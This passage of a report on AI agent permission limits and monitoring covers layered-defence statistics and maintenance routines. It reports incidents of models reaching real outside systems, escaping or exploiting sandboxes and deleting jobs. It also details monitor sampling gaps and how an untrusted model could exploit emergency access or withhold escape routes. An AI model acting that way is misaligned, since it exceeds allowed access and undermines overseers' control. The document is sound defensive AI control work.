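Suppose the company instead counts 20 attacks that get past both layers. That is still better than the limits alone, which let through 30. But monitoring stops only 10 of those 30, when the company expected it to stop 21. Its miss rate has risen from 30% to 67%, because the attacks that get past the limits are the ones it is bad at catching.

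The difference between the nine predicted successes and the 20 actual ones is probably not due to chance. If each arm has its own random sample of attacks, the 95% interval for the ratio of actual to predicted successes runs from about 1.2 to 4.1. With 14 actual successes instead of 20, the interval would include 1, and the company couldn't rule out that the two layers fail independently. Using the same 200 attacks in every arm would be better, because the company could then see which ones got past both layers.

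The extra successes could come from a shared fault or from attacks that are hard for both layers, and the two causes call for different repairs. To find out which it is, the company can group the attacks by kind and repeat the calculation within each group:

| Kind of attack | Neither layer | Limits only | Monitoring only | Predicted with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data outside | 80 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
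| Harmful use of an action the task needs | 40 | 28 | 28 | 19.6 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 36 | 19.8 |

The totals are the same as before, but the prediction is now almost exactly 20. In this case, both layers are weak against harmful uses of permitted actions, but they don't share a fault. The company should look for a better check on those uses. If successes were still well above the prediction within each group, a shared fault would be the more likely cause.

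*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In all 15 pairs of defences that the test could measure, both defences tended to fail on the same prompts, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. More attacks got past the whole set than multiplying the individual failure rates predicted. When the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, almost all of the association disappeared. None of the seven defences was a set of handwritten rules, so the four-way test is needed to show whether permission limits overlap with a model's judgement more or less than these defences overlapped with each other.

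If the company instead counted only two successes, the limits would be making attacks easier for the monitor to catch, perhaps by forcing the attacker to use more conspicuous routes.

Each arm also needs a set of harmless tasks, because the limits and the monitor together may disrupt harmless work more, or less, than their separate effects would suggest. Limits could reduce the monitor's false alarms, but an agent that has been refused an action may try an unusual route to finish its task, and the monitor may stop that too.

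### What zero successes shows

Suppose none of the 200 attacks succeeds when both layers are on. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Attacks without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
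|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kodathala's zero in 20 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 14% for each model.

A 0% attack success rate is also little evidence for the limits unless the same attacks succeed without them. One of Muruaga's categories, an attack that removes a user from Slack, had a success rate of 0% both with and without them, so that result doesn't show that the limits helped.

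The upper limit on the success rate assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the agent would try. An untrusted model chooses its attacks, and it may choose one that the testers left out. This matters especially for a fixed limit, which gives the same answer to the same request every time. Sending one forbidden request 3,000 times is therefore only one test, and it doesn't show that the success rate for other requests is below 0.1%. The company should instead test every route to the harm that it can identify, including those from its reach calculation. If the script gets through even once by a route that the calculation marked as closed, the table or the enforcement is wrong.

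Public benchmarks are now a weak source of attacks for testing what the limits add. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) report that a simple defence between the agent and its tools achieved an attack success rate of 0%, or the lowest possible, on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. When Muruaga compared Bounded Agents with Progent on AgentDojo, neither let any attacks through, so the comparison couldn't show which was more secure.

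Attacks designed for a particular defence are a harder test. Dongol cites research in which such attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Muruaga wrote 23 attacks for an adversary who knows the whole system, and all of them turned out as the theory predicted. But Muruaga also designed the limits, and someone who overlooked a route when writing the rules will probably overlook it again when testing them. The company should have people who didn't write its limits design the attacks, and let them see the rules and the reach table.

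A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, within its assumptions. Dongol proves that injection adds no leaks to the messages an attacker sees if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use, and does so before the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds for any plan and whichever instructions the model obeys, provided that each instruction triggers only one call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. The proof has been verified with a proof checker. The theorem also assumes that every call goes through the monitor, which the company can check only by testing the system it has built.

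## Keeping the limits in force over time

A test shows that the limits worked on the day it was run. Someone may later change a network setting, add a tool or widen a role's permissions to finish an urgent job, and the company's description of what its agent can do is then no longer true. The agent usually keeps working, so nobody complains. In several cases from 2026, people learned that the description was wrong only through damage, a general security alarm or a search of old records.

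### Settings that don't match the description

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the connection.

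The fault went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

That search missed some records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a letter to the company about the first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office (2026) objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. The objection is fair, since Anthropic started the search only after another company's disclosure.

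Trying to reach an outside address from the machine where the model works could have revealed the fault on the first day. Reading the prompt would not have revealed it, because the prompt contained the same mistake. Anthropic lists validating every internet path before a test among the measures that would have helped.

The false description may also have misled the models. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. In September it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A working limit would have been enough in either case, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

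Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the model access. But it is not a permission limit, so testers also have to verify that the model is isolated before every evaluation.

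### Grants that are too wide

A permission setting can match its description and still be a mistake. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the problem partly to staff having judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and not revisiting that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

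The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs that went wrong used Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, a rate of 21%. The other used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. None of the 44 runs with the remaining five models went wrong. These rates are rough, because many of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, but they show that a permission that seemed harmless with several models can be dangerous with the next.

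Excess permissions have no visible effect until an agent uses them. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Comparing the settings with the documentation would not have caught this, because the two agreed. The company needs to record why it granted each permission and for which model, and to reconsider it when the model changes. AISI now requires staff to actively justify internet access. It is also adding to these tests the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations.

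### Enforcement that fails

Enforcement can fail even when the grant and the setting are both right. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems.

A company has to try to get past its own boundary and watch for signs that an agent already has, because a review of the settings can't find a flaw that nobody knows about. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It has also built a classifier to detect models probing the boundary or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

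Such faults may be fairly common. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found that models had taken advantage of various misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising any system outside them.

### Limits that people loosen for convenience

People also widen limits on purpose to get work done. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft describes this growth as quiet, incremental and rarely revisited. It also warns about teams that grant administrator rights to get a pilot project working and never revoke them. It gives no figures for how often either happens.

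Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without a prompt. It also reported that 43% had rules that let the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing every command. A further 5% had allowed every shell command outright. Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

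Anthropic does not make clear whether the 43% and 5% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of users had a very broad rule. Either way, the trend is towards less checking, because the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

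With these rules, the agent no longer needs the user's approval for a whole class of actions. Users approve nearly all prompts, so skipping one loses little protection. The larger problem is that a rule written for one task also applies to every later task. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a company has to delete the rules it doesn't want.

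Sometimes a whole company deliberately decides to expand a model's access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine and made its developers more productive. The added productivity may be worth the risk, but tests and damage estimates made for the old limits don't cover the new access.

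### What a developer discloses about its monitoring

When a limit has loosened, only the live checks remain, so it matters how much they cover. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 give outsiders some idea. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed internal monitoring and security controls among the safeguards against sabotage by its own models, and rated that risk "very low but not negligible". The August report, which covers events up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". It also gives sampling rates for the monitors that review most employees' use of AI after the fact, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes at length:

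| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and output in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, in addition to the above | 0.02%, not consistently |

If a system samples each call independently at a rate of 0.2%, it has a 99.8% chance of missing a harm that takes one call and a 37% chance of missing one that takes 500. On lightly sampled traffic, fixed limits are therefore most valuable against harms that take only a call or two.

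People review only a small part of what the monitors cover. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 sequences of actions a week, after a second stage has filtered out common false alarms. According to thezvi, that stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the true alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. A METR researcher who tested the monitoring from inside the company found weaknesses, though METR (2026) judges that current models would have great difficulty defeating it.

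ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which agents had neither working permission checks nor monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, and in late August it wrote that monitoring covered most other forms of internal agent use.

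A live check can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for contractors who give feedback on its models. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so the log would have been empty even if there had been misuse. A later search of the transcripts Anthropic had kept found no evidence of concerning misuse.

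The February report listed real-time filters among the safeguards and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic revised that earlier rating to "low". Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, and nobody could have learned of it from reading the February report.

Readers can verify little of this. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge the monitoring's overall effectiveness from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. For example, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Disclosures about access have similar gaps. The August report lists ten controls that protect the models' weights (the files that make up a trained model). According to ai.rud.is, the report redacts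 caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six.

Outside reviewers with access to private material can do more. METR used non-public documents to examine the February report's section on automated research, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The review concerned what the models could do, not how well Anthropic monitored them, but it shows that a reviewer with access may disagree with the developer.

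METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers who trust METR don't have to guess whether the missing passages matter. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The trust had not requested one for the August report.

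A company that buys an agent should therefore not count on the developer's monitoring when it sets its own limits, because it can't test that monitoring the way it can test its own live checks.

### A maintenance routine

Each of these faults needs a different check. For the maintenance agent, the company might use this schedule:

| When | What the company does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
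| Before each run | Tries to reach an outside address from the agent's machine | An open connection |
| Every day | Attempts each forbidden action from the agent's account, and sends the live check an action it should block | Broken enforcement, or a check or log that has stopped working |
| Every month | Compares granted permissions with used ones | Roles and allow rules that have grown |
| When a temporary grant ends | Confirms that the credential no longer works | Temporary access that has become permanent |
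| When a tool, agent or model changes | Repeats the reach calculation and reconsiders each grant | New routes to harm, and grants that suited an older model |
| Every few months | Practises shutting the agent down | Credentials that keep working after the shutdown |

The company can test a limit by running a script that attempts the actions it forbids, using harmless targets such as a dummy customer record and an outside address that the company owns. If a limit fails at a random moment and the company tests it every T days, the failure lasts T/2 days on average before a test finds it. With monthly tests that is 15 days, in which the maintenance agent takes 15,000 actions. Daily tests reduce this to half a day and 500 actions.

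A failed attempt doesn't always mean the limit works, because the target may be down. The script should make the same attempt from an account that has the permission and confirm that it succeeds. It should also check that the refusal appears in the log and that the alert reaches a person. That last step would have exposed the contractors' missing filters on the first day.

A script tests only the escape routes its author thought of. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for a way out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. This can find unexpected routes, but an untrusted model might not report one it could use later, so a different model should also try. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, because agents that can't complete a task legitimately often look for other ways to do it.

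**Comparing granted with used permissions.** The company should question every permission that an agent holds but hasn't used in the past 90 days. Some of these will be needed for rare jobs, such as an annual update, and the company can grant them again when the time comes. A reviewer should also ask which task needed each permission the agent did use, because agents sometimes use a broad tool where a narrow one would do, and an untrusted model could use a permission occasionally just to avoid losing it.

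**Letting temporary grants expire.** Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Suppose the company makes one new grant a week, each for a job that takes a day. If grants expire after a day, the agent holds an extra permission one day in seven. If they never expire, it holds 52 extra permissions after a year, and any of the 1,326 pairs among them could be dangerous in combination. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval. The credential service should enforce the expiry, because people can easily ignore a calendar reminder.

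A new tool or agent can open a route between permissions that were safe before, so the reach calculation needs to be repeated after each addition. It also needs to be repeated after an update to an existing tool, which can open such a route without changing the list of tools. Microsoft recommends fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will take about 42 more for every hour its shutdown is delayed. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes. Each agent should have its own credentials, because withdrawing a shared credential stops every agent that uses it, which may make people hesitate.

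### Emergency access

Sometimes the limits block an urgent repair. Suppose the live service fails at night, and the maintenance agent has written a fix but can't merge it without approval. The company can call an employee who can approve the fix, or it can prepare for such emergencies by always letting the agent merge without approval.

Calling someone takes time. If an outage costs £300 a minute and the employee takes 15 minutes to respond, six times a year, the delay costs £27,000 a year. In the earlier table of invented figures, one harmful merge attempt cost £17,000 on average, even with a live check. Permanent access is cheaper only if the company expects fewer than about 1.6 harmful attempts a year. For sending data outside, where an attempt cost £170,000, the break-even point is about one attempt every six years. The company doesn't know how often an untrusted model will try, so it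 has good reason to accept the delay, especially before allowing data to be sent outside.

One compromise is to give the agent the permission for an hour during an emergency. This limits how long it can misuse the permission, but an untrusted model could wait for an emergency or cause one. A person should therefore declare the emergency and, if possible, apply the agent's fix themselves instead of granting the permission. If the agent has to act itself, the permission should cover only one system and expire automatically. The company should decide in advance what such a grant can include, because people who approve nearly everything on an ordinary day are unlikely to be more careful during an outage.

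Emergency access should never include permission to change the limits, the monitor or the log, because the agent could then make its temporary access permanent. The company should also store the emergency credential where the agent can't reach it. Otherwise the agent in effect has emergency access all the time.

Afterwards, reviewers should examine everything the agent did with the extra access. At its normal pace, the agent takes about 42 actions in an hour, and reviewing them uses up two days of the audit budget. The company should also count how often people use the procedure. If they need it every week, the ordinary limit is probably too tight for the work, and a narrow permanent permission with a good check may be safer than a broad one that people keep switching on in a hurry.
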